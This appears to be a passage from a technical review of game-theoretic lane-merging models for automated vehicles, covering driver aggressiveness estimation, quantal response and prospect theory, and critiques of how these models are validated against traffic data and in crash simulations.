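Knowing how the average driver behaves is little help to an automated vehicle that has to merge in front of a particular driver. During the merge, Yu, Tseng and Langari's 2018 controller signals, makes small sideways movements and tries to estimate that driver's aggressiveness from the response. Its safety payoff uses time headway, and aggressiveness determines how much weight the driver gives to safety compared with keeping space ahead. In simulator tests with programmed and human drivers, Yu, Tseng and Langari found that the controller changed lanes in a human-like way and did better than controllers with fixed rules.

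A payoff of this kind appears in work by Woo and Ahn (2024), in *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models*:

payoff = (1 − β) × safety payoff + β × space payoff

The weight β rises from 0 to 1 with aggressiveness. Suppose yielding gives the lag driver a safety payoff of 0.6 and a space payoff of −0.4, and blocking gives the same numbers with the signs reversed. The driver yields if β is below 0.6. At a longer gap, the safety payoffs might be only 0.2 and −0.2, so the driver yields if β is below 1/3. A driver who blocks at the longer gap and yields at the shorter one must have a β between 1/3 and 0.6.

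The estimate depends on the driver having noticed the merging vehicle. In *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes*, Yoo and Langari (2020) model both inattentiveness and aggressiveness, and observe that the two can look alike from outside. A short headway could come from tailgating or inattention. The difference matters to a merging vehicle because an aggressive driver will usually brake to avoid a crash and an inattentive one may not.

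Zhang (2019), in *Game Theoretic Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving*, a dissertation supervised by Langari, extends the approach by estimating several weights during driving, including those on speed and acceleration. In one simulation, the driver behind opened a large gap when the automated vehicle signalled, and the vehicle then changed lanes. In another, a person driving the other car prevented the first attempt, and the automated vehicle merged later. *Application of Game Theory to Interactive Lane Change Decision Making*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, compared its model's decisions with recorded human driving and found that estimating aggressiveness let the automated vehicle change lanes more efficiently while staying safe.

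Zhang, Han and Grammatico (2023), in *An Efficient Game-Theoretic Planner for Automated Lane Merging with Multi-Modal Behavior Understanding*, describe a planner that can move the automated vehicle partway towards the lane marking to find out whether the other driver will yield. In its model, a driver unwilling to yield responds as if the merging vehicle were further away. With the model's parameter set to 2, a vehicle 20 metres ahead in the next lane counts as 80 metres ahead, and as 40 metres once it reaches the lane marking. The lag driver in the running example would then react to a TTC of 16 seconds at first and 8 seconds when the merging vehicle reaches the marking, while the automated vehicle measured 4 seconds.

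Lin and Tian recommend Bayesian games for merges where the other driver's intentions are uncertain. Each player in these games assigns probabilities to the opponent's possible types and updates them. In the invented game at the start of the report, merging is the better choice only if the lag driver yields more than two-thirds of the time. Suppose 60% of drivers are cautious and yield 90% of the time, and the rest are pushy and yield 20% of the time. The overall chance of yielding is 62%, so the automated vehicle should wait. Suppose it then signals, and 80% of cautious drivers ease off in response but only 20% of pushy ones do. If this driver eases off, the chance that they are cautious rises to 86% and the chance that they will yield rises to 80%, so merging becomes the better choice. If the driver doesn't ease off, the chance of yielding falls to 39%.

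### Choices that include error

A driver can still misjudge the situation, whatever their estimated aggressiveness. A quantal response equilibrium allows for such errors by assuming that each player is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes chooses worse ones. In the usual version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff), where the expected payoff depends on the other player's probabilities. *EvoQRE* (2026), which applies the idea to traffic simulation, notes that players choose at random when λ = 0 and approach a Nash equilibrium as λ grows without limit.

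In the invented game, with λ = 0.25 for both drivers, the subject driver merges 45% of the time and the lag driver yields 60% of the time, so the worst outcome, in which the subject merges and the lag driver blocks, occurs 18% of the time. With λ = 0.5, these figures are 80%, 90% and 8%. Both values of λ give a single equilibrium, whereas the Nash version had three. At λ = 1, there are several equilibria again.

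Suppose the subject vehicle is automated and always chooses its best action, while the human lag driver still has λ = 0.25. If the lag driver expects a merge, they yield 82% of the time. Merging then has an average payoff of 1.8, which is better than waiting, so the automated vehicle merges. The lag driver blocks 18% of the time, because the automated vehicle's accuracy does not reduce the human's errors.

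Arbis and Dixit fitted this type of model to the Interstate 80 merges. Of 735 cases in which a ramp vehicle passed a motorway vehicle, they kept the 397 in which both were travelling at 10 km/h or more. The ramp vehicles averaged 31 km/h and the motorway vehicles 17 km/h. The decision moment is when the ramp vehicle pulls ahead, so the ramp vehicle is the faster one and TTC is undefined. Arbis and Dixit instead used speed squared, which is proportional to kinetic energy and so represents how bad a crash would be. It enters a driver's payoff only when the ramp driver merges and the motorway driver doesn't give way.

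For motorway drivers, the fitted term worked roughly as intended. The faster they were travelling, the more they lost by refusing to give way to a car that merged. For ramp drivers, the term became a penalty only when the target-lane leader was more than about 16 km/h slower than the ramp vehicle. The average difference was 14 km/h, so in a typical merge the ramp driver's own crash energy hardly affected the decision.

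Ramp drivers merged more readily as the end of the acceleration lane approached, while motorway drivers became less likely to give way. In Kang and Rakha's safety score, by contrast, a shorter remaining lane raises the lag driver's payoff for yielding. An automated vehicle that delays its merge on the assumption that drivers yield more near the end of the lane might therefore be less likely to be let in.

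Arbis and Dixit fitted the model to 70% of the data and predicted the rest, repeating this ten times. On average, 45.3 of the 119 ramp drivers in a test set merged and the model predicted 44.7, while 23.0 motorway drivers gave way and the model predicted 25.4. They also report matching standard deviations, but they calculated these from the totals, so the match adds no separate evidence. Accurate totals don't show that the model can predict individual drivers. Arbis and Dixit also didn't compare the model with a Nash equilibrium on the same data, so the test doesn't show how much the error terms help. The share of motorway drivers who gave way is unclear, because the paper reports 54% for the full sample and the test sets imply 19%.

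The fit shouldn't be carried over to motorway speeds. The penalty for refusing to give way shrinks as the motorway driver's leader gets further ahead, and beyond about 37 metres it becomes a reward that grows with speed squared. In the running example, the leader is 54.5 metres ahead of the lag vehicle, so the formula would reward blocking more at 30 m/s than in a slow merge in heavy traffic. The average distance to the leader in the data was only 10 metres.

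Chung and colleagues fitted separate values of λ for human drivers and Waymo's automated vehicles. They first classed each driver's behaviour as cooperative or defective. Lane changers counted as cooperative if they moved over slowly and gently, and lag drivers if they slowed down. For human lag drivers, λ was 1.87 when a person changed lanes in front of them and 2.35 when a Waymo vehicle did. For Waymo vehicles in the lag position, it was 2.18. They conclude that people behave more consistently towards automated vehicles than towards each other.

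That conclusion is less secure than it appears from the numbers. In the formula, λ always multiplies the payoffs, so doubling λ and halving every payoff gives the same probabilities. A higher λ could therefore mean that drivers made fewer errors or that they had more at stake. The model also predicted totals better than individual events. It estimated 632.9 cooperative lag drivers per test set against an actual 630.6, but it correctly predicted only 27% of the cases in which the lag driver cooperated and the lane changer didn't. Chung and colleagues cite inaccuracies in the dataset as a reason to treat the study as a demonstration of a method.

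A single λ for each driver may also be too simple. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) argues that drivers' rationality depends mainly on their sense of collision risk and on how the other driver behaves. In a merge, a lag driver might therefore choose carelessly at a TTC of 10 seconds and much more carefully at 3 seconds.

### Payoffs that weigh losses above gains

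Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, changes the payoffs, whereas quantal response keeps them and adds error to the choices. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, and give small probabilities too much weight. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that losses count about 2.25 times as much as gains. Samer Hamdar, one of the researchers on the Waymo study, used prospect theory with other colleagues in a 2008 car-following model.

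In the invented game, a subject driver who merges gains 4 if the lag driver yields and loses 8 if not. If the subject driver weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, the loss counts as 18, and merging is worthwhile only if the lag driver has at least an 82% chance of yielding, instead of 67%. Adding Tversky and Kahneman's probability weights raises this threshold to about 90%. A human driver with these preferences would pass up merges that an automated vehicle with the same original payoffs would make.

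The effect on the lag driver depends on the driver's reference point. Yielding has a payoff of −2 and a blocked merge has a payoff of −8. If the reference point is an undisturbed journey, both are losses and both are multiplied by 2.25, so the driver still yields when the chance of a merge is above 25%. But a courteous driver might regard slowing down for merging cars as normal. Keeping the gap closed is then a gain of 2 if the other car waits and a loss of 6 if it merges. Only the loss is multiplied by 2.25, so this driver yields when the chance of a merge is above 13%.

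An automated vehicle can't observe the human driver's reference point, and payoffs fitted to merging data would already include some of the driver's loss aversion. A large penalty for blocking predicts the same choice as a moderate penalty multiplied by a loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25. To distinguish them, researchers would need repeated choices by the same drivers with different amounts at stake, as in the simulator experiments.

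### Should an automated vehicle rely on the human to yield?

Zhang, Han and Grammatico argue that planners which predict other vehicles' movements before planning their own can be too conservative, because they ignore how the others would respond. Waiting on a ramp for a gap that needs no response can also be dangerous. A car that has stopped at the end of the acceleration lane and then accelerates at 2 m/s² needs a 225-metre gap to a lag vehicle travelling at a steady 30 m/s. Merging earlier requires much less of the lag driver, who in the running example has to brake at about 0.6 m/s² and would have had to slow down for the target-lane leader anyway.

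Very cautious merging may also look less human. Woo and Ahn showed 92 participants videos of a car cutting in and asked whether a person was driving. 69% thought so when the driver was human and 63% when it was the game-based controller, a difference that was not statistically significant. The figure was 35% for a controller that waited until TTC was long enough and then moved over at constant speed. The TTC rule may not explain this low figure, because in a smaller follow-up, in which participants drove the other car, their judgements depended on how the merging car steered, moved sideways and slowed down. A merge that looks human is also not necessarily safe.

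One objection to relying on the human is that an automated vehicle merging at a TTC of 4 seconds makes the lag driver responsible for preventing a crash without that driver's agreement. Human drivers often do this to each other, but a human who cuts in shares the danger, while an empty automated taxi has nobody on board. Fleet size also matters, because if one lag driver in 10,000 looked away for the full 4 seconds, a fleet making 100,000 such merges a day would meet an average of ten of them daily.

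Based on Chung and colleagues' counts from the Waymo data, human lag drivers cooperated in 32% of lane changes by Waymo vehicles and 25% of those by human drivers. People may be more willing to make room for an automated vehicle. But the lag drivers in the cooperative group slowed by an average of 5 m/s, and their hardest braking averaged 3 m/s², the most that UN Regulation 157 allows an automated lane change to require, so some of them may have had little choice. The two kinds of vehicle may also have changed lanes in different places and traffic, and the percentages don't account for this.

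Human lag drivers also more often had reason not to cooperate with Waymo vehicles. The fitted payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma in 13% of those lane changes, compared with 3% when a person changed lanes. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do. In Chung and colleagues' simulations of repeated encounters, cooperation still grew over time, whatever the share of automated vehicles. The simulated drivers tended to copy neighbours of the same type who were doing better, whereas drivers on a real motorway seldom learn how a stranger's merge turned out.

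A person merging in front of an automated vehicle can also rely on it to yield. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) cites field tests in which prototype automated vehicles helped human drivers merge in live traffic. Chung and colleagues cite an experiment in which 18 drivers accepted smaller gaps with an automated vehicle than with a human-driven one. If people learn that automated vehicles always yield, they may cut in closer, and whoever is behind the automated vehicle then has to do the extra braking.

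An automated vehicle can rely less on the human driver yielding if it waits for signs of yielding before it commits. Suppose it indicates while staying in its own lane. If the lag driver does nothing, the lag TTC drops from 4 seconds to 3 after one second. If the driver brakes at 1 m/s² during that second, it drops only to 3.9. The vehicle can then merge if TTC has nearly stopped falling and stay in its lane if it hasn't. But TTC would change in the same way if the lag driver were slowing for the target-lane leader and had not noticed the indicator.

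## How the game models perform against traffic data and in simulation

Researchers test merging games by comparing their predictions with the choices of recorded drivers, or by letting the games control simulated vehicles and counting the crashes. A game can predict drivers' choices well and still cause crashes in simulation. For example, if a game predicts 95% of choices correctly and all its errors are merges into gaps that real drivers refused, a simulated driver following it would enter such a gap in one of every twenty decisions. The recordings don't contain the outcome of those merges, because no real driver attempted them.

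### Predicting recorded choices

In *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model*, Kang and Rakha used 1,504 observations from vehicle paths recorded on US Highway 101 in Los Angeles one morning in June 2005. They classified the subject driver's action by which gap the driver was using (alongside, ahead or behind) and the lag driver's action by the spacing between the two vehicles. They then changed the classifications that did not seem to match the drivers' intentions. They fitted the game to the 685 observations from 7:50 to 8:20 and tested it on the 819 from 8:20 to 8:35.

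The fitting program searched for the 26 coefficients that gave the recorded pairs of actions the highest total probability at equilibrium. The table shows how often each version was right. The earlier payoffs, from a 2018 paper by the same researchers, used expected gaps, relative speed and the remaining distance, but not time-to-collision (TTC). A higher rate factor gives more weight to the latest rounds.

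| Version of the game | Correct, fitting data | Correct, test data | Errors in 819 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier payoffs, one-shot** | 74.5% | 75.8% | 198 |
| **New payoffs, one-shot** | 87.6% | 88.0% | 98 |
| **New payoffs, repeated, rate factor 0.6** | 82.9% | 80.5% | 160 |
| **New payoffs, repeated, rate factor 1.0** | 83.9% | 85.3% | 120 |
| **New payoffs, repeated, rate factor 1.4** | 86.4% | 86.9% | 107 |

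The new payoffs halved the number of errors. TTC may have contributed, but Kang and Rakha also added time headway, put all the variables on a common scale and changed the payoff for running out of road. They cite an instrumented-car study in which TTC was a major factor in lane-changing decisions, but the study had only five participants.

Repeating the game did not improve the predictions. The one-shot version made nine fewer errors than the best repeated version, a difference too small to show that either is better. Versions that gave more weight to old rounds did worst, probably because a driver's current gaps and speeds predict the next action better than those from several seconds earlier.

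The test data come from the same ramp as the fitting data and begin when the fitting data end. Good results therefore show that the game can predict the next 15 minutes of traffic on that ramp, but not that it would work on another ramp or in faster traffic.

The fitted coefficients also varied widely between versions. The weight on the subject driver's safety when merging in front of a yielding driver was 23.5 in the one-shot game, 74.8 in the repeated game with a rate factor of 0.6, and 8.4 with a factor of 1.6. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by the same positive number leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, so the data can't determine the absolute size of any weight. The fitted values therefore don't measure how much drivers care about TTC.

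### What a high score can hide

Most recorded merges were cooperative, with the lag driver accepting the merging vehicle, which makes a high score easier to reach. If 700 of the 819 test observations had been merges in front of a yielding driver, for example, a rule that always predicted this outcome would be right 85% of the time. A game that got all 700 right, but only 21 of the other 119, would match the best game in the table at 88%. It would still miss most of the cases in which a driver waited or blocked, which matter most for safety.

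Kang and Rakha acknowledge that the data are too unbalanced to show whether repeating the game helps. When they varied the gaps and speeds, the fitted game never predicted that the subject driver would wait while the lag driver yielded, which they attribute to the shortage of such cases in the data.

Accuracy can be misleading when most drivers stay in their lane. Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, used drone recordings of German motorways to predict whether a driver would move into a tight gap. The study used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the payoffs that would explain observed choices. Drivers stayed in their lane in 78.5% of the cases, so always predicting "stay" would have been more accurate than the most accurate of Song's games, which was right 76.4% of the time.

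The game can still be useful, because an automated lag vehicle needs warning of cut-ins and the rule would never give one. Song deliberately gave up some accuracy when fitting the games so that they would detect cut-ins. The most accurate game detected 24% of them. Another, which also used the previous half second of movement, detected 49%, but its accuracy was only 72.1%. This second game would probably be the better choice for a warning system.

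Song also found that drivers cut in more often when the TTC to the lag vehicle was shorter. This is probably because a faster target lane is more attractive, and the lag vehicle's higher speed also shortens TTC. If a payoff includes TTC but has no separate term for the speed a driver could gain, fitting it to data could produce a higher payoff for a shorter TTC. In Song's simplest game, the weight on a general safety score was positive, at 2.0, but this was the highest value the fitting procedure allowed, so the best-fitting weight could be larger.

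The problem is more severe for models of discretionary lane changes than for models of merging from an acceleration lane, where drivers have to move over whether or not the next lane is faster.

Some datasets contain no refusals. The events that Chung and colleagues took from Waymo's recordings are all completed lane changes. Their game predicts how each driver behaves once a lane change has begun, so the test can't show whether the game can identify when to stay in lane. They also left out lane changes at average speeds above 25 m/s, to keep to speeds reasonable on urban roads.

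### Predictions at gaps outside the data

Another way to test a game model is to vary the gap and speed and see when its decision changes. Kang and Rakha did this at the start of a 250-metre acceleration lane, with motorway traffic travelling at 80 km/h. They measured spacing from front to front, so each bumper-to-bumper gap is 4.8 metres shorter.

| Lag spacing | Speed of the subject vehicle | TTC to the lag vehicle | Predicted actions |
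|---|---|---|---|
| **10 m** | Up to 7 km/h slower | 2.7 s or longer | Merge and yield |
| **10 m** | 7 to 10 km/h slower | 1.9 to 2.7 s | Merge and block |
| **10 m** | At least 10 km/h slower | 1.9 s or shorter | Wait and block |
| **20 m** | Up to 20 km/h slower | 2.7 s or longer | Merge and yield |

The game responds sensibly to TTC, since a smaller gap or a higher closing speed makes the subject driver more likely to wait. But it recommends merging 5 metres ahead of a lag vehicle that is closing at 7 km/h. The lag vehicle's headway would then be less than half a second, which leaves its driver little time to react.

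In the second row, the subject driver merges while the lag driver closes the gap. Kang and Rakha interpret this as competition, in which one driver will eventually have to give in. The game leaves this conflict unresolved, so the rest of the simulation has to prevent a crash.

### Four models in one simulator

Solernou and colleagues compared the safety of three games and a rule-based model in the same traffic simulator. The first game, published by Liu and colleagues in 2007, has no explicit term for TTC or headway. The merging driver either moves over or waits for the next gap, and the lag driver either yields or blocks. The merging driver tries to spend as little time as possible on the acceleration lane, and the lag driver tries to change speed as little as possible. The payoffs depend on the accelerations that each pair of actions requires. Liu and colleagues had tested their game against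 recorded merges and reported relatively high accuracy.

The other two games were Yu, Tseng and Langari's, which uses headway, and Kang and Rakha's, which uses TTC and headway. The rule-based model was Gipps's gap-acceptance rule. All four used the same car-following model.

The first test road had three motorway lanes and an acceleration lane only 40 metres long. Motorway traffic aimed for 14 m/s and ramp traffic for 9 m/s, so a merging vehicle at its target speed would reach the end of the acceleration lane in less than five seconds. In heavy traffic there were 100 vehicles per mile, about 50% above the density at which the road reaches capacity. Solernou and colleagues ran each model 20 times, for an hour each time. The table gives averages per run, and the last column is the number of crashes divided by the number of merges.

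| Model | Merges | Lane-change conflicts | Lane-change crashes | Crashes per 100 merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Liu's acceleration game** | 2,509 | 25 | 736 | 29 |
| **Yu's headway game** | 2,540 | 135 | 715 | 28 |
| **Kang and Rakha's game** | 2,179 | 510 | 226 | 10 |
| **Gipps's rules** | 1,737 | 325 | 0 | 0 |

Liu's game had the fewest conflicts and the most crashes. FHWA's conflict-analysis software counts an encounter as a conflict if TTC and post-encroachment time fall below their thresholds but the vehicles don't touch. If they do touch, the software counts a crash instead, so a model's conflict count can fall because near misses have become collisions.

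Adding the crash and conflict columns gives 761 dangerous encounters for Liu's game, 850 for Yu's, 737 for Kang and Rakha's and 325 for Gipps's rules. Per merge, Kang and Rakha's game produced slightly more dangerous encounters than Liu's, but about 97% of the encounters in Liu's game were crashes, compared with 31% in Kang and Rakha's. Counting only conflicts would make the worst model look best, and counting all dangerous encounters would make the games look similar.

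Kang and Rakha's game did much better in lighter traffic. With half as many vehicles on the road, it had 12 lane-change crashes per run, against 167 for Liu's game and 185 for Yu's. Its crash count was about a fourteenth of Liu's in light traffic but nearly a third in heavy traffic, where merging was harder.

Solernou and colleagues describe a trade-off between traffic flow and safety, because the games with the most crashes also moved the most vehicles. That trade-off is doubtful. In heavy traffic, Liu's game produced a flow of 10,029 vehicles an hour over three lanes, or about 3,340 per lane, while Kang and Rakha take 2,400 per lane as the maximum in their own simulations. The simulator must be letting vehicles drive on after a crash, since a real motorway with a crash every five seconds would come to a standstill.

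The crash counts also depend on rules outside the games. After a driver decided to merge, the simulator checked for a time gap of only 0.4 seconds behind and 0.5 seconds ahead. These values came from observations of real merges, where drivers adjust their speeds continuously. In the repeated games, a driver who still intended to merge at the end of the lane merged even if it was dangerous. A rule that stopped the vehicle instead would have produced fewer crashes and longer queues.

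### The Interstate 80 results

The second test recreated about 500 metres of Interstate 80 in California, with vehicle numbers and speeds based on three recorded periods of congested traffic. Motorway vehicles had target speeds between 4.8 and 7.8 m/s. Solernou and colleagues ran each model 20 times in each period and analysed 15 minutes of each run.

| Lane-change crashes per run | 4:00–4:15 pm | 5:00–5:15 pm | 5:15–5:30 pm |
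|---|---|---|---|
| **Liu's acceleration game** | 26.6 | 10.6 | 4.0 |
| **Yu's headway game** | 23.9 | 10.3 | 2.4 |
| **Kang and Rakha's game** | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| **Gipps's rules** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value of 0.05 corresponds to one crash in 20 runs. Kang and Rakha's game also had two rear-end crashes across those runs. The other two games had more rear-end crashes than lane-change crashes in every period, and Yu's had up to 61 rear-end crashes per run. Kang and Rakha's game did not differ significantly from Gipps's rules on conflicts or on the severity measures (TTC, post-encroachment time and deceleration).

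The contrast with the short ramp suggests that these results depend heavily on the road. The longer lane gives drivers more rounds in which to change their decisions, and slower traffic leaves them more time to brake. Kang and Rakha had also fitted their game to congested Californian traffic, so Interstate 80 was closer to the conditions they had used than a 40-metre ramp with a target speed of 14 m/s.

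The models differed little in the number of merges on Interstate 80, and none was consistently closest to the recorded traffic. Gipps's rules came nearest to the real number of merges in two of the three periods, while Yu's game best matched the time vehicles spent on the acceleration lane in all three. Most real drivers used the whole lane and merged smoothly. Simulated drivers tried to merge as soon as they were allowed to, which produced a spike in merges near the start of the lane. Real drivers use the lane to match speeds, so a simulation without this behaviour will probably produce shorter TTCs than those in real traffic.

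Simulated conflicts in Liu's game and Yu's game correlated best with the real merging conflicts, with coefficients of 0.58 and 0.56, compared with 0.30 for Gipps's rules and 0.27 for Kang and Rakha's game. This is weak evidence of realism because the recording has only one conflict count for each of three periods, and Solernou and colleagues repeated each count 20 times to match the simulation runs. The correlations therefore mainly show whether simulated conflicts rose and fell across the periods in the same order as real ones. Liu's game also produced many crashes, while the recording contained none, apart from some apparent overlaps caused by errors in the measured positions.

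### Why time-to-collision can't take the credit

Of the three games, the one with TTC in its payoff crashed least. It also differed from the others in several ways that could explain the result:

| | Liu's game | Yu's game | Kang and Rakha's game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety measure in the payoff** | None | Headway | TTC and headway |
| **Drivers can change their minds** | No | Yes, every 0.3 s | Yes, every 0.5 s |
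| **Earlier rounds count** | No | No | Yes |
| **Payoff depends on where the lane ends** | Yes, through time spent on the lane | No | Yes |

Solernou and colleagues attribute the crashes in Liu's game to its single round, because drivers can't correct a bad decision. They attribute the crashes in Yu's game to the fact that it doesn't represent the end of the lane, so a driver who keeps postponing the merge may make a dangerous one at the last moment. They attribute the performance of Kang and Rakha's game to repetition, memory, knowledge of the lane's length and fitting to real merges, and do not list TTC among the reasons.

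Including TTC in the score probably did not make drivers more cautious overall, because TTC is nearly always longer than headway, and averaging the two usually makes a gap look safer than headway alone would. TTC could still have helped by distinguishing vehicles that were approaching quickly from those that were merely close.

To measure the contribution of TTC, a researcher could run Kang and Rakha's game with and without the TTC half of the score, refitting the coefficients each time and changing nothing else. A second pair of runs could do the same for the payoff for the end of the lane. If crashes increased only when the lane-end payoff was removed, the lane's end would be the better explanation. Solernou and colleagues kept each game's features together because they were comparing published models. They also had to fill in details that the original papers omitted, and they gave vehicles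 in Yu's game each other's true aggressiveness instead of having them estimate it.

To isolate the effect of repetition, Kang and Rakha compared one-shot and repeated games in their own simulation of five vehicles. The two games behaved almost identically in three cooperative merges. In one competitive merge, the lag vehicle started 7.5 metres behind the subject vehicle, front to front, and was travelling at 90 km/h against the subject vehicle's 75 km/h. The gap was 2.7 metres and the TTC about 0.65 seconds. In the repeated game, the subject driver waited until the lag vehicle had passed, while in the one-shot game the driver kept switching between waiting and merging. In both, the subject vehicle finally merged behind the lag vehicle.

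Compared with the one-shot game, repetition therefore made the decisions steadier in this example but did not prevent any crashes. A separate rule allowed the subject vehicle to move over only when the gaps ahead and behind were large enough. Once it did, a car-following model with its own collision avoidance controlled the speeds. Because these safeguards are outside the payoff, a simulation can run safely even if the game makes poor choices. Kang and Rakha checked the simulator by comparing graphs of simulated and recorded merges for one lane change and one overtaking manoeuvre, without statistical tests.

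Solernou and colleagues conclude that game models need strong added safety constraints. This agrees with the results for Gipps's rules, which avoided crashes without using payoffs. A crash-free simulation is therefore weak evidence that a model's safety payoff works, because the constraints may have prevented the crashes.

### A distance payoff tested with time-to-collision

Nour and colleagues based the payoff on the distance between planned paths but tested the model partly with TTC. They simulated half an hour of saturated traffic on a four-lane stretch of the M50 motorway in Dublin, with one lane closed for a kilometre. They compared the simulator's standard lane-changing model with one in which the game controlled the vehicles that had to leave the closed lane and the followers in the target lane.

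Both versions ran with the same ten random seeds, so they faced the same random variation in traffic. In one set of runs, all vehicles had Level 2 automation, which requires a supervising driver on a real road. In the other, they all had Level 4, which can drive without one in the conditions it is designed for.

| | Level 2, standard | Level 2, game | Level 4, standard | Level 4, game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
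| **Conflicts per minute** | 525.5 | 342.9 | 288.4 | 286.1 |
| **TTC at the 5th percentile** | 0.62 s | 1.97 s | 11.51 s | 16.05 s |
| **Share of TTCs under 2 s** | 28.0% | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.3% |

All three improvements were statistically significant with Level 2 vehicles, although the one at the 5th percentile was only barely so (p = 0.048), and none was significant with Level 4 vehicles. The share of short TTCs with Level 4 vehicles fell to about a ninth of its original value, but it varied too much between seeds for ten runs to rule out chance (p = 0.27). The standard Level 4 vehicles also had less room for improvement because they already kept long TTCs and cooperated more in lane changes.

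The program may count some conflicts more than once. Even at 2,400 vehicles per lane per hour, four lanes carry only 160 vehicles a minute, so 525 conflicts would be more than three per vehicle. The program also counts a conflict when vehicles come very close sideways, whatever their TTC, which probably explains why the Level 4 conflict rate stayed the same while the share of short TTCs fell.

The TTC test isn't fully independent of the safety payoff, even though the payoff is based on distance. If two vehicles in the same lane keep constant speeds and their TTC is below the six seconds that the plans cover, their paths collide and the safety payoff is zero. The game therefore already penalises short TTCs at steady speeds. The test is still more informative than it would be if the payoff used the same formula, because the vehicles can change speed and the payoff also measures how closely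 they pass.

The game also controlled both vehicles, so the follower yielded whenever the equilibrium plan required it, but a human lag driver would have no such plan to follow. The reduction in conflicts could come from coordinating the two vehicles, and a simple central rule for who goes first might achieve some of it.

Results from fully automated traffic may not carry over to roads with human drivers. *Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* (2026) cites a review of 44 studies of merging control for connected automated vehicles. The review found that models that assume full automation systematically fail on multi-lane roads, where human drivers change lanes freely and vary in the gaps they accept. Nour and colleagues plan to test their game in mixed traffic.

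### When the payoff is also the yardstick

If a model is tested on the same measure it uses as its payoff, a good result may show only that the optimisation worked. Suppose one controller accepts a merge only if the lag vehicle's TTC is above 3 seconds or the gap isn't closing, and another accepts it only if the lag vehicle's headway is at least 1 second. In both of the merges below, the lag vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s.

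| Merge | Lag TTC | Lag headway | TTC controller | Headway controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5 m gap, equal speeds** | None | 0.17 s | Accepts | Refuses |
| **35 m gap, closing at 12 m/s** | 2.9 s | 1.17 s | Refuses | Accepts |

Counting TTCs below 3 seconds gives no conflicts for the first controller and one for the second, while counting headways below 1 second gives the reverse. Each controller does better on the measure that matches its own rule, so neither result shows which is safer. A test that uses the same measure as the controller also misses the same risks. For example, the TTC controller and the TTC test both treat the 5-metre cut-in as harmless.

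The same problem arises with other measures. Wang and colleagues tested a merging controller in simulated traffic with 30%, 60% and 90% automated vehicles. The controller's safety cost is the braking a vehicle would need if the one ahead braked in an emergency. This cost falls as the "critical distance" grows, and they also used the critical distance to judge safety. At 90% automation, it was 114 metres for their controller, 109 for an earlier game model and 105 for a rule that lets vehicles merge in order of arrival. Their controller searches for low values of the cost, so it should be expected to do well on this measure.

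On the safety measure, all three methods gave the same results at 60% automation as at 90%, to the centimetre, so these two cases provide only one test. At 30% automation, the new controller still did best, but the earlier game model did about 10 metres worse than the simple arrival-order rule. Using a game model does not automatically improve a merge, even in light traffic with an average of five seconds between vehicles.

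TTC can be a reasonable safety measure when used with another. *A Game Theory-Based Approach for Modeling Freeway On-Ramp Merging and Yielding Behavior* (2022) used drone video to develop a merging game for an all-automated ramp and tested the game's safety with TTC. A comparison of headways and required braking would also show whether vehicles avoided short TTCs by keeping more space or only by matching speeds in very small gaps.

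Crash counts avoid the circularity, but their reliability depends on how realistic the simulated drivers are. *Trust-MARL* reports collision rates for a ramp joining a two-lane motorway, with shares of automated vehicles from 0% to 100%. The learning part of its controller penalises a vehicle for being less than 4 metres behind the one ahead, whatever their speeds. At 900 vehicles an hour, a rule-based method had collisions in 10.5% of merges with only human drivers and 5.2% with only automated vehicles. The new controller reduced the rate with only automated vehicles to 2.5%.

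A flow of 900 vehicles an hour is less than a fifth of what two lanes can carry at 2,400 each. One in five vehicles came from the ramp, and if 10.5% of these collided, there would be about 19 collisions an hour in light traffic, far more than on any real motorway. The controller may still be better than the rules it replaced, but halving an unrealistic crash rate is weak evidence of how many crashes it would prevent on a road.

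*Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network* also cites a study of ten intersections in Shanghai that estimated annual crashes by combining simulated conflicts with a statistical method for rare events. The estimates were accurate only after the researchers calibrated the simulated drivers to both traffic efficiency and safety. A merging simulation could meet a similar standard by reproducing the TTCs and headways recorded on a ramp before it is used to compare payoffs.

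## Errors from assuming constant speed and a shared lane

The time-to-collision (TTC) formula assumes that the vehicle behind is faster, that neither vehicle changes speed, and that both travel along the same line. A merge can break all three assumptions within a few seconds. Researchers have devised a fix for each, but these need more data or computing time.

Computing time matters in a game because one decision can need many time-to-collision values. A game with six outcomes that checks four neighbours for each would need 24. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues, 2025) cites ten updates a second as the minimum for collision avoidance, and at that rate the game would need 240 values a second. A planner that compares 50 paths for one vehicle with 50 for the other needs 2,500 values per decision.

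### When the gap isn't closing

One car follows another at 30 m/s with an 8-metre gap. Both travel at the same speed, so the pair has no finite TTC. Then the leader brakes at 6 m/s², and the follower brakes equally hard one second later. During that second the leader covers 27 metres and the follower 30, so the gap shrinks to 5 metres and the closing speed rises to 6 m/s. Both cars then slow at the same rate, so the closing speed stays at 6 m/s and they collide about 1.8 seconds after the leader first braked.

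In a lane change, TTC is often undefined for at least one pair of cars, because the subject vehicle is rarely closing on its new leader while its new follower is closing on it. *Method for Comparison of Surrogate Safety Measures in Multi-Vehicle Scenarios* (2023) compares the risk ahead with the risk behind when a car moves in between two others. It uses inverse TTC because the comparison fails if either TTC is undefined. However, inverse TTC is zero for any two cars travelling at the same speed, whether one is tailgating the other or they are a kilometre apart.

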